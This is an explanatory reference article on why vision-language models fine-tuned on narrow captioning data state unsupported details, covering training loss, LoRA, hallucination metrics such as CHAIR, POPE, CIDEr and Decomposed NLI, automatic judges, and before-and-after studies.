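# Hallucination in vision-language models fine-tuned on narrow captioning data

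## How a vision-language model is fine-tuned to write captions

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image along with text. A separate network, the vision encoder, first turns the image into vectors that the language model can process. The model can describe a picture on request, but developers who need a particular kind of description often train it further on examples of that kind, such as photographs with long itemised descriptions or chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. This further training, called fine-tuning, usually gives the model the desired style quickly. The fine-tuned model may also state details that the image does not support, which captioning research calls hallucinations.

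An invented illustration shows the pattern. A photograph shows a dark green bicycle against a brick wall, next to a blue door. The basket on the handlebars is empty, and a small brass plate beside the door carries a house number. A model with no training on the task and no examples to follow, only the instruction to describe the photograph, might write this zero-shot caption:

> A bicycle is parked outside a building.

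After fine-tuning on long, detailed captions, the same model might write:

> A dark green bicycle with a wicker basket leans against a red brick wall, to the left of a blue wooden door. The basket holds two baguettes. A small brass plate beside the door reads "Dentist".

The zero-shot caption is true but general enough to fit thousands of other photographs. The fine-tuned caption has the form and detail that the task needs, but it mentions baguettes and a dentist that are not in the photograph. It has higher coverage (the share of what should be described that the caption describes) but lower precision (the share of its statements that are true). Both errors are plausible, so a reader without the photograph could not spot them.

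Real models do not always follow this pattern. Bucciarelli, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Image Captioning*, fine-tuned the open model LLaVA on short captions and saw something closer to the reverse. In the examples they print, the zero-shot captions are longer and often contain invented details, such as a 2013 vintage for a wine bottle whose photograph shows no year. Whether the zero-shot or the fine-tuned caption contains the error depends a good deal on what the training captions look like.

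### From the image to the next word

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, which consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Most later models keep this design. The vision encoder divides the image into patches and produces a grid of vectors. The projector, a small network, converts these vectors to the width of the language model's word vectors. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) writes the two steps as v = f(I) and x = g(v), where I is the image, f the encoder and g the projector.

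The language model then receives one sequence containing the projected image vectors and the vectors for the words of the prompt. It processes the image vectors exactly as if they were words, as Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) put it in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions in the sequence, so the position where the next word will go can draw on the patch with the brass plate. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the model produces a stop token.

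The language model never receives pixels, so it cannot recover details that the encoder drops. The usual encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, learned by matching images with texts. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), this favours high-level meaning at the expense of texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. To reduce this loss, Qwen3-VL, an open model family described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), feeds vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. However, its projector combines each two-by-two block of features into a single vector, which saves computation but leaves less room for small text.

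Some newer designs drop the encoder and pass raw image patches directly to the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs across a range of sizes in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* They found that encoder-free models needed more computation at every size, and they predict from fitted curves that captioning will be among the last tasks on which these models catch up. Captioning models are therefore likely to keep the encoder.

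The final step also matters for hallucination because the probabilities always sum to one, whatever the encoder's output. After "A small brass plate beside the door reads", the model must produce some continuation, even if the encoder did not capture the letters clearly. It can write that the text is illegible, but only if training has made those words likely at that point.

### What the training loss measures

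Fine-tuning on captions needs pairs of an image and a reference caption. For one pair, the standard loss is the cross-entropy, which Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, give in essentially this form:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, v; θ)

Here v is the image, x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reference caption, and θ is the model's weights. The sum runs over all T tokens. The term p(…) is the probability that the model gives to the reference's next token, given the image, the prompt and the reference's earlier tokens. Training adjusts θ to reduce L, which raises the probability the model gives to the reference caption.

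The training loss depends on the probability the model gives to each token of the annotator's caption, and it has no term that compares the caption with the image. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token given 0.1 adds about 2.3. Suppose an annotator wrote that a bicycle's basket is "full", although the photograph shows it empty. A model that gives "empty" a probability of 0.9 has at most 0.1 left for "full", so its loss at that word is at least 2.3. A model that gives "full" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, so training moves the weights toward the false word. The accuracy of the fine-tuned model's captions therefore depends on the accuracy of the training captions and on whether the model can detect what they describe in the image.

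The model also learns to leave out what its reference captions leave out. Jain and colleagues point out that a short reference caption can yield a low loss while omitting much of what is visible.

Each probability in the formula is conditioned on the image, and using the image is often the best way to predict the reference. But many words can be predicted from the words before them, and for those words the model can reduce the loss without using the image. Chen and colleagues note that in their encoder-free models, the loss applies only to text tokens, so the image positions receive a learning signal only when the text attends to them.

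Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, measured how much each generated word depends on the image. They had a fine-tuned LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters describe 500 photographs, and compared each token's probability given the clean image with its probability given a copy almost completely obscured by noise. The difference was small for most tokens. These image-invariant tokens included most of the invented objects and most of the correctly named ones. About 95% of the invented objects lay within three tokens of an image-invariant token, but this is weak evidence by itself, because most tokens are image-invariant and almost any word has one nearby. Ordinary fine-tuning gives all tokens equal weight in the loss, so a preposition counts as much as a detail read from the image, such as the number on a door.

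A language model can answer some questions about images without seeing them. Lee and colleagues connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a projector. The system correctly answered 56.8% of MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with images. As a control, they withheld the images, and it still answered 42.3% correctly, compared with 12.2% for random guessing. Exam questions contain far more text than a request for a caption, so how much the model can do without the image will differ for captions.

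Training also differs from use in the text the model continues. During training, the model predicts each token after the reference caption's earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When it writes a caption, it continues from its own words. If it has already written that the basket holds something, it has to name the contents next.

### Three rounds of training

Training uses the same kind of loss at several stages, on very different data. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. Qwen3-VL's pretraining began with a stage that updated only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text recognition data. The developers then trained all the weights on about a trillion tokens of mixed images and text, followed by two further stages on longer sequences. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a first stage that trains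 only the projector, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged until full training starts.

Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer requests. For LLaVA, Liu and colleagues first aligned the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, detailed description and reasoning. They computed the loss only on the answers and the marker that ends each answer, so the model learned what to write and where to stop. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers from human captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. Newer models add other training at this stage. For example, Qwen3-VL's post-training includes imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning.

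The result is the base model, which writes the zero-shot caption. The last step is fine-tuning on narrow captioning data, image-caption pairs in a single style or domain. These datasets are comparatively small. COCO, the standard set of everyday photographs, has a little over 120,000 images with five short captions each. Because every example contains the same kind of text, the model is trained on nothing else during this step and may get worse at tasks it could do before, which is called forgetting.

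### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights of the part being trained. Bucciarelli and colleagues fully fine-tuned the projector and the language model, about 7 billion parameters in total, and kept the vision encoder frozen. In that setup, fine-tuning can change how the model uses the encoder's output but cannot make the encoder capture finer detail.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces the product W₀x in a layer with W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the frozen weight matrix and x is the layer's input. If W₀ is d by k, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 128, training adjusts about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like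 the base model. After training, developers can merge BA into W₀ without slowing the model, or keep it separate so that they can swap it for another or remove it to restore the base model exactly.

Prompt learning changes even less. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, kept a language model frozen and trained only a few input vectors, a "soft prompt" that need not correspond to any real words. Bucciarelli and colleagues started from the vectors of an ordinary written prompt, 48 in all, and let training adjust them. Their figures for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, trained for four passes over COCO, were:

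| Technique | What training changes | Trainable parameters | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Projector and language model | 7 billion | 64.3 kWh |
| LoRA (rank 128) | Low-rank additions to the layers | 319.8 million | 59.5 kWh |
| Prompt learning | 48 input vectors | 19.7 thousand | 12.4 kWh |

The last count looks ten times too low, since 48 vectors at this model's width of 4,096 contain about 197,000 numbers. Either count is less than 0.01% of the model. LoRA saved little energy here; it mainly saves memory and storage.

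Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but falls behind once the data exceed what its added weights can store. Those supervised experiments trained only on text and compared loss, and two captioners with the same loss could still differ in how many false details they state.

### Why people fine-tune captioners

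The general reason to adapt an existing model is to save money and time. Training a new one can take weeks and cost up to millions of dollars, according to Zhu and colleagues. There are also more specific reasons, such as matching an organisation's house style. Caption styles differ greatly. In samples that Jain and colleagues measured, COCO captions averaged 10 words, while those in ImageInWords, a set of very detailed human descriptions, averaged 171.

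Specialist fields need captions that use their vocabulary and include the details that matter to them. Roberto and Kim (2026), in *MIRCaps*, cite a COCO caption, "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", that is no use for video surveillance because it omits the bus's colour, whether it is parked or moving, and whether anyone is boarding. They built a dataset with these details and fine-tuned small models on it, one with only 256 million parameters. Small models can run fast and cheaply on local hardware. *VisionPangu* (2026) similarly fine-tunes a model with 1.7 billion parameters on long human-written descriptions.

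Another use is captioning photographs for blind people. The VizWiz dataset contains 39,000 photographs taken by visually impaired people, each with five captions. Someone who relies on such a caption cannot check it against the picture, so an invented detail is often worse than a missing one, for example when the photograph shows a medicine label. Fine-tuned captioners also write training data. The Qwen team used a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model to rewrite web captions for Qwen3-VL's pretraining, so Qwen3-VL could learn false details from that model's output.

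Most research on where unsupported details come from uses open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The research bears on why these details appear after fine-tuning even when the training captions are accurate, whether the loss of the base model's knowledge explains them, and what the zero-shot caption offers as an alternative if it is safer but leaves out what the task needs.

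## What counts as an unsupported detail and how it is measured

An unsupported detail is a statement that the image does not confirm. Early research checked only objects, so a caption failed if it named something absent from the picture. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that later work extended the term hallucination to attributes and relations, and eventually to any inaccuracy. Its own experiments still use objects, because these have the clearest correct answers. Dense captions need the wider definition, since much of each caption describes colours, counts, positions and visible text.

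The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides object hallucinations into intrinsic ones, where the object is wrong or definitely absent, and extrinsic ones, where nobody can verify the object from the image. If a caption mentions baguettes in a bicycle basket, the hallucination is intrinsic when the photograph shows an empty basket and extrinsic when a closed lid hides the contents. Both are unsupported details, because a reader would take either as a description of what the photograph shows.

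### Borderline cases

An omission, as in the zero-shot caption of the bicycle, lowers coverage but not precision. Counts are harder to score. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish et al., 2024) includes a photograph of three limousines under a monorail track, with its caption from DOCCI, a dataset of long human-written descriptions. A caption with "vehicles" in place of "three limousines" omits the number and the type. "Two limousines" is true in strict logic, since three limousines include two, but it should score as an unsupported detail because readers take a count as complete.

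A subjective remark can be checked against a picture only if it makes a claim about something visible. The same paper has a caption that calls a scene of ducks on water "peaceful and tranquil". That is a judgement, and two people can disagree about it without either misreading the photograph. "The water is calm" could be checked, because waves are visible. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by prompting their captioning model for verifiable facts rather than emotional atmosphere or guesses about what happens next.

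Many scores compare a caption with a reference caption rather than with the image, so they can count a true detail as unsupported if the reference omits it. In Yanuka and colleagues' paper, a fine-tuned LLaVA model's caption for a photograph of a roulette wheel includes a "black and gray carpet". The human reference describes the wheel, the table and the surrounding casino at length but doesn't mention a carpet. Someone would have to check the photograph to tell whether the model invented the carpet or the annotator left it out.

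A caption can include true details that come from outside knowledge rather than the image. The DOCCI caption places the monorail in "Las Vegas, Nevada". The photograph shows the word "SAHARA" on a hotel, and someone who knows the city could work out the location from that. Because the image alone does not establish the location, an evaluator should separate such a claim from inventions and check it against another source. The same applies when a radiologist writes "unchanged since the last scan". Even if true, such claims can be poor training material. When Yanuka and colleagues' software simplified this caption for a model that could not read the sign, it removed the hotel's name but kept the city.

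Annotators for *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) labelled each sentence correct, incorrect or unknown. They used "unknown" for objects too small to recognise and for invisible properties such as smell or wind. The evaluation leaves out the unknown sentences, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but means that a caption isn't penalised for inventing the smell of fresh bread.

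### Counting objects with CHAIR

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced in two versions:

CHAIR per object = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

The CHAIR software picks out the nouns in a caption, uses a list of synonyms to map them to the 80 object categories of COCO, and checks each against the objects known to be in the image. "Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives the example of an image of a woman on the phone, which a model captioned "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". There is no bench in the image, so one of the caption's three objects is invented. The per-object CHAIR score is therefore 0.33, and the caption counts as a failure in the per-caption score.

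The list of known objects combines COCO's object labels with the objects in the human captions, because each source has gaps. COCO labels only dining tables, while people also write "table" for a coffee table. People also often leave visible objects out of their captions. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, they measured more hallucination than there was.

CHAIR is easy to run and repeatable, but it checks little of a dense caption. It only covers objects in COCO's categories, which include bicycles but not baguettes, doors or brass plates. A wrong colour or misread sign does not affect the score.

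The per-caption version also depends heavily on caption length. If each object has an independent 5% chance of being invented, 14% of captions with three objects will contain an error, as will 40% of captions with ten. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) tested two generations of LLaVA, both with 7 billion parameters, on 500 COCO images. The original model's captions averaged 58 words, and 35.4% of them contained an invented object. LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 101 words, and 50.0% contained one. The per-caption score alone makes LLaVA-1.5 look far worse than it is, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented was only slightly higher, at 15.4% compared with 13.8%, and LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 77.1% of the objects present, compared with 64.8% for the original.

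The wording of the prompt can change the CHAIR score. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Its per-object CHAIR rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and it scored worse than a model it had outperformed with the first prompt. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning must therefore use the same prompt and report caption length and coverage alongside CHAIR.

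### Asking yes-or-no questions with POPE

Li and colleagues proposed POPE to avoid these problems. It replaces the caption with direct yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their main test used 500 COCO images with six questions each, half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image. The last set, which they called adversarial, is the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best model they tested, was 88.7% accurate on the random set and 74.4% accurate on the adversarial one.

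POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which can be misleadingly high for a model that answers "yes" to every question. Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so such a model has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. One early model did answer "yes" to every question, and LLaVA did so for more than 95% of them.

POPE may be too easy for newer models. *DASH* (2025) found that the open model PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" to only 137 of the 4,500 POPE questions about objects that are absent according to COCO's labels. After relabelling those images, *DASH* found so much label noise that it judged the benchmark saturated. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels across the benchmark, and the ranking of models changed notably.

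Using POPE to evaluate captioning is also difficult because it measures a model's answers to questions, which may not match its captions. Li and colleagues found good agreement between answers and captions in the two models they checked. InstructBLIP said "yes" to all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 to 961 of 1,034. But both were general instruction-following models. A model fine-tuned only on captions may answer questions badly, or no longer answer with "yes" or "no", while its captions stay accurate. A fall in its POPE score could then reflect forgetting rather than hallucination.

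### Comparing wording with CIDEr

Captioning papers have long reported scores for similarity to human captions. A common one is CIDEr, from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*. It breaks the candidate caption and each reference into n-grams, which are sequences of one to four words. It then weights every n-gram by its share of the sentence and by its rarity across the dataset. In a dataset of 1,000 images, a phrase in the references of 500 images gets a rarity weight of log 2, or about 0.7, and a phrase in the references of two images gets log 500, or about 6.2. For n-grams of length n, the score is the average cosine similarity with the m references:

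CIDErₙ(c, S) = (1/m) Σⱼ g(c)·g(sⱼ) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(sⱼ)‖)

Here c is the candidate, S is the set of references s₁ to s_m, and g(…) is the vector of weighted n-grams. The final score is the average of the scores for the four n-gram lengths.

The CIDEr formula does not use the image. An invented object lowers a caption's similarity score slightly, and other matching words can make up the difference. A caption that mentioned a nonexistent bench scored 0.87, while the accurate "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54. Across three models, Rohrbach and colleagues found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.26 between a caption's CIDEr score and the absence of invented objects. Training directly for CIDEr often increased hallucination. In one model, it raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

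Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr to measure how closely a caption resembles what most people would write, and they warned that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". CIDEr is therefore a poor measure of whether fine-tuning makes captions more accurate. A model trained on a dataset's captions picks up their phrases, which raises its score even if its accuracy doesn't improve, while an accurate zero-shot caption in different words scores low. They also found that five references per image were too few to capture how most people would describe it, so they collected 50, whereas dense captioning datasets often have only one.

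### Decomposed NLI

Yanuka and colleagues built Decomposed NLI for long captions. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) splits the caption into propositions, each a single claim that someone could check, and leaves out duplicates.
2. The same model compares each proposition with the reference caption and labels it entailed, contradicted or neutral.
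3. The evaluator counts the labels and computes the scores.

The caption about the ducks yields three propositions in the paper's illustration. "There are ducks swimming in the water" is entailed, "There are at least four ducks visible" is contradicted, and "The atmosphere is tranquil" is neutral. The scores are:

Precision = entailed propositions / propositions in the caption

Coverage = entailed propositions / propositions in the reference

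Contradiction precision = contradicted propositions / propositions in the caption

Contradiction recall = contradicted propositions / propositions in the reference

The paper calls the first two descriptiveness precision and recall. Its printed formulas for the contradiction scores swap the two denominators, but its prose gives the definitions above. Its human evaluation results also fit those definitions, since precision and contradiction precision add up to 100%.

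The measure is weakest on neutral propositions. A neutral proposition may be subjective, or it may be a visual claim that the reference does not cover, like the roulette wheel's carpet, and that cannot be verified from the text alone. Yanuka and colleagues write that they discard neutral labels, but their automatic percentages for entailed and contradicted propositions add up to well under 100%, so the neutral ones evidently stay in the denominator. A caption therefore loses precision if it includes many true details that the annotator skipped.

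To test the method, the researchers had three people judge each of 2,812 propositions against the image itself and took the majority label. They measured agreement with phi, a correlation for two-way labels that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association. Phi was 0.73 with the original human captions and 0.67 with synthetic captions written by Gemini, a difference the researchers attribute to the human captions being more detailed and reliable. Both figures exclude neutral cases and cover only the choice between entailed and contradicted.

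The automatic method's percentages can be inaccurate even when they correlate well with human judgments. For two small models fine-tuned on the synthetic captions, PaliGemma and TinyLLaVA, the method found nearly equal shares of contradicted propositions, 38.9% and 38.1%. Human judges found 19% and 52.1%. The human figures are noisy because they come from only 20 images per model, but a difference this large between the two methods could reverse a comparison between models.

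### One score or two

Suppose a reference contains 10 propositions. Caption A contains 6 statements, of which 5 are supported and 1 is false. Caption B contains 14, of which 8 are supported, 4 are false and 2 are undecidable. Each supported statement matches a different proposition in the reference.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5/6 = 83% | 8/14 = 57% |
| Coverage | 5/10 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
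| False statements | 1 | 4 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Caption B has four times as many errors as caption A but a higher F1, because its extra coverage outweighs its lower precision. F0.5, a variant that gives precision more weight, puts A ahead by 0.74 to 0.61. If the evaluator drops undecidable statements from the total, B's precision rises to 67% and its F1 to 0.73.

No single weighting of coverage and correctness suits everyone. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed over which they valued more. F1 uses a fixed weighting, so papers should not report it alone but should include precision, coverage and the number of false statements.

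### How reliable automatic judges are

Decomposed NLI is only as good as the model that applies the labels, and small models can fail completely. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) used a text-only model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a description of a video frame supported a claim. The model rejected all 40 claims under a strict prompt, including one that used "squirrel" where the description used "squirrel character", and rejected none when prompted to tolerate paraphrase.

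Other methods have a vision-language model check statements against the image, so they don't need a complete reference. They depend instead on the judge model's ability to detect errors. HalDec-Bench, a benchmark by Saito and colleagues, tests this ability on more than 93,000 human-labeled sentences from ten captioning models. It uses AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random correct sentence above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 50. The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 79.8, and GPT-5 averaged 77.9.

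The averages combine very different scores for different captioners. Both judges scored about 85 or 86 on captions from older open models such as LLaVA-NeXT, whose mistakes are relatively plain. Stronger captioners make fewer but subtler errors. On Gemini-3-Pro's captions, no judge exceeded 62.2, and Gemini-3-Pro itself scored 54.2, barely better than guessing. Saito and colleagues found that judges generally favour their own model's captions. This calls for some caution about Decomposed NLI as well, since Gemini models wrote the synthetic captions, split the outputs and labelled them.

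The judges also systematically rated sentences near the start of a caption as more accurate, even when those sentences were wrong. They were poor at catching errors in the number of objects or the direction an object faces, both of which are common in dense captions.

Finding the exact wrong words is harder still. Wang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro describe 1,000 images, including photographs, charts, film frames and posters, in captions that averaged over 200 words. Annotators corrected the factual errors, and each judge then tried to mark the words they had changed. The best F1 was 0.13 on these real errors and 0.66 on artificial ones that another model had inserted into the corrected captions. A method that does well on artificial errors may therefore miss most real ones, although the ranking of judges was similar on both. The task is hard because the captions come from a strong model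 and the score depends on matching individual words.

Both benchmarks tested models available in early 2026, and newer judges may do better. Combining judges helps somewhat. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of two comparable models, AUROC rose in most cases, by up to 4.5 points. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) uses a committee of five judges from four model families. The human labels the committee learned from had agreement levels of about 0.33, 0.67 and 1.0, so people also disagree about which words are unsupported.

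For the smaller open models studied in most of this research, the evidence favours using a strong judge from a different model family to compare averages over many captions, but it does not justify trusting the judge's verdict on a single caption. A human check of a sample is affordable. Wang and colleagues paid 12 yuan for each caption without errors and 17 yuan for each one with errors, so checking 200 captions at those rates would cost at most 3,400 yuan.

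## Captions before and after fine-tuning compared

The most direct way to measure how fine-tuning affects accuracy is to caption the same images with the same model before and after fine-tuning, then compare the precision and coverage of the captions. Few studies do this. Papers on fine-tuned captioners often leave out the base model and instead compare two sets of training captions, or compare their own fine-tuned model with other developers' general models. Yanuka and colleagues, for instance, conclude that small models hallucinate more when fine-tuned on dense captions, but they report results only for fine-tuned captioners. Studies that include the base model disagree about whether its captions were better. Much of the disagreement corresponds to differences in the length of the training captions and the strength of the base model.

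### Long captions and small models

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *ReflectCAP*. They fine-tuned two open models, InternVL3.5-4B (4 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (7 billion), on 9,647 human captions from DOCCI. They used LoRA with a rank of 64 on the language model's layers and made three passes over the data. The original and fine-tuned versions of each model then described 400 images from ImageInWords, a separate dataset.

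The evaluation measured precision by splitting each caption into single statements and checking them against the image and the human reference. It measured coverage by counting how many questions from a prepared list about each image could be answered correctly from the caption alone.

| Model | Training captions | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None (zero-shot) | 64.1% | 54.9% | 59.1 |
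| InternVL3.5-4B | Human | 58.2% | 56.5% | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 57.9% | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Human | 57.1% | 58.0% | 57.6 |

The share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's statements that failed the check rose from 31.7% to 42.9%, an increase of about a third. If the fine-tuned captions were also longer, the number of false statements per caption rose by more than that. Coverage rose by 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.6 points for InternVL3.5-4B. Both models lost accuracy and gained almost no detail, unlike the model in the invented bicycle captions at the start of this reference, which became more detailed as it became less accurate. One likely reason is that the zero-shot prompt, "Describe this image in detail", already asked the base models for a full description. Fine-tuning would have had more to add if the base models had written one-sentence captions.

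Stopping earlier would not have helped much. Min and colleagues also scored the models after each pass over the data. After the first pass, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was already worse than its base version on both measures, with precision at 57.0% and coverage at 55.7%. Its precision hardly changed after that, while its coverage rose slowly to 58.0%. InternVL3.5-4B's precision was 59.4% after one pass and 58.2% after three.

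The same paper also reports training with the same images and settings, but with captions generated by its own prompting method instead of the human ones. Precision then ended slightly above the zero-shot level, at 66.5% for InternVL3.5-4B and 69.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and coverage rose by more than five points in both. So LoRA training on detailed captions does not lower precision by itself, and something about the human captions must be responsible. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, but an 11-point drop is much harder to explain that way.

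Captions written by a model can cause the same damage as human captions. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 or 10,000 detailed image descriptions written by the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The images came from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data. On POPE, the test with yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an F1 of 85.87 before fine-tuning, and Qwen3-VL-8B did better, at 88.91. Yet every fine-tuned version of LLaVA scored below 85.87, and the score kept falling as the number of training descriptions grew.

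The POPE scores alone could reflect forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found the same trend on AMBER, a benchmark that also scores free descriptions. The CHAIR score, which counts invented objects, got worse. So did the Cog score, which counts the invented objects that people would also tend to imagine in such a scene. The decline with more data is harder to interpret. Larger training sets usually also mean more training steps, so the cause could be the extra descriptions or the longer training.

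The paper illustrates the problem with a picture of a room. A stronger model describes a mouse near a laptop and a floor lamp in the background. The fine-tuned model leaves these out and adds a mirror above the fireplace and a blue wall, neither of which is in the picture. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a supervision-perception mismatch, meaning that the training captions contain visible details the model being trained cannot make out. Parameter count does not reliably predict when this will happen, since Qwen3-VL-8B is barely larger than LLaVA-1.5-7B but is much newer and has better vision.

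### Stronger models lose less

A developer can get a model to imitate long human captions by fine-tuning it or, without changing its weights, by putting a few examples in the prompt. Min and colleagues tried prompting with eight models, using three randomly chosen human captions as the examples. The table lists the models by their zero-shot precision.

| Model | Precision, zero-shot | Precision, three examples | Coverage, zero-shot | Coverage, three examples |
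|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 64.1% | 49.4% | 54.9% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.3% | 49.9% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 71.9% | 64.9% | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.5% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.3% | 71.3% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.9% | 77.1% | 62.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.2% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.6% | 81.9% | 68.1% | 71.5% |

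Precision fell in all eight models. The two weakest lost 15 and 18 points, and their coverage fell as well. The two GPT-4.1 models lost less than two points of precision and gained three to five points of coverage, and they were the only models whose F1 improved. The model's initial quality matters more here than its size. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 5.0 points of precision, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with four times as many parameters, lost 7.0. All eight models date from 2025, so the strongest current models may lose even less.

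Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost more precision from three captions in its prompt than from three passes of training on 9,647 such captions. A prompt cannot erase anything from a model's weights, so imitating detailed human captions is enough to cause a large drop in precision without any forgetting. This doesn't prove that fine-tuning lowers precision in the same way. Small models also tend to handle long prompts badly, and they may have carried details from the examples into captions of unrelated images. The fall in coverage in the two weakest models also fits that explanation.

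*PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) may be a counterexample. The team fine-tuned its open models on DOCCI and compared their captions with those of several general instruction-tuned models on 100 DOCCI images. Five people rated each sentence against the image, and the majority rating was used. A sentence counted as non-entailed if the image contradicted it or was not enough to tell whether it was true. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's averages.

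| Model | Fine-tuned on DOCCI | Non-entailed sentences | Characters per sentence | Non-entailed sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (7B) | No | 42.6% | 128 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | No | 40.6% | 94 | 1.7 |
| VILA (7B) | No | 28.6% | 101 | 2.5 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | Yes | 34.3% | 60 | 3.1 |
| PaLI (5B) | Yes | 32.9% | 94 | 3.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | Yes | 28.4% | 69 | 2.2 |
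| PaliGemma 2 (10B) | Yes | 20.3% | 69 | 1.5 |

After fine-tuning on dense captions, PaliGemma 2 with 3 billion parameters had a smaller share of faulty sentences than LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion. The difference can't be attributed to fine-tuning alone, because there is no row for PaliGemma 2 before fine-tuning, and the general models differ from it in their language model, vision encoder, image resolution and training data. A fair baseline would be hard to construct because its developers built PaliGemma 2 as a starting point for fine-tuning and did not tune it to follow instructions, so it has no natural way to respond to a request for a detailed description.

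Measuring errors per sentence also favours the fine-tuned PaliGemma models, because they write short sentences. If each claim in a caption has an 85% chance of being right, a sentence with two claims has a 28% chance of containing an error, and a sentence with three claims has a 39% chance. The difference between PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-1.5 is about that large. Sentence length cannot explain everything, though, because the fine-tuned PaLI model writes sentences as long as LLaVA-1.5's and a smaller share of them are faulty. PaLI still has more than twice as many faulty sentences per caption as LLaVA-1.5, because its captions are much longer.

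Steiner and colleagues also used human ratings on these 100 images to choose which versions of the fine-tuned models to keep. They retrained the chosen versions on more data, then reported ratings on the same images. The general models were not selected this way, so the comparison somewhat favors the fine-tuned ones.

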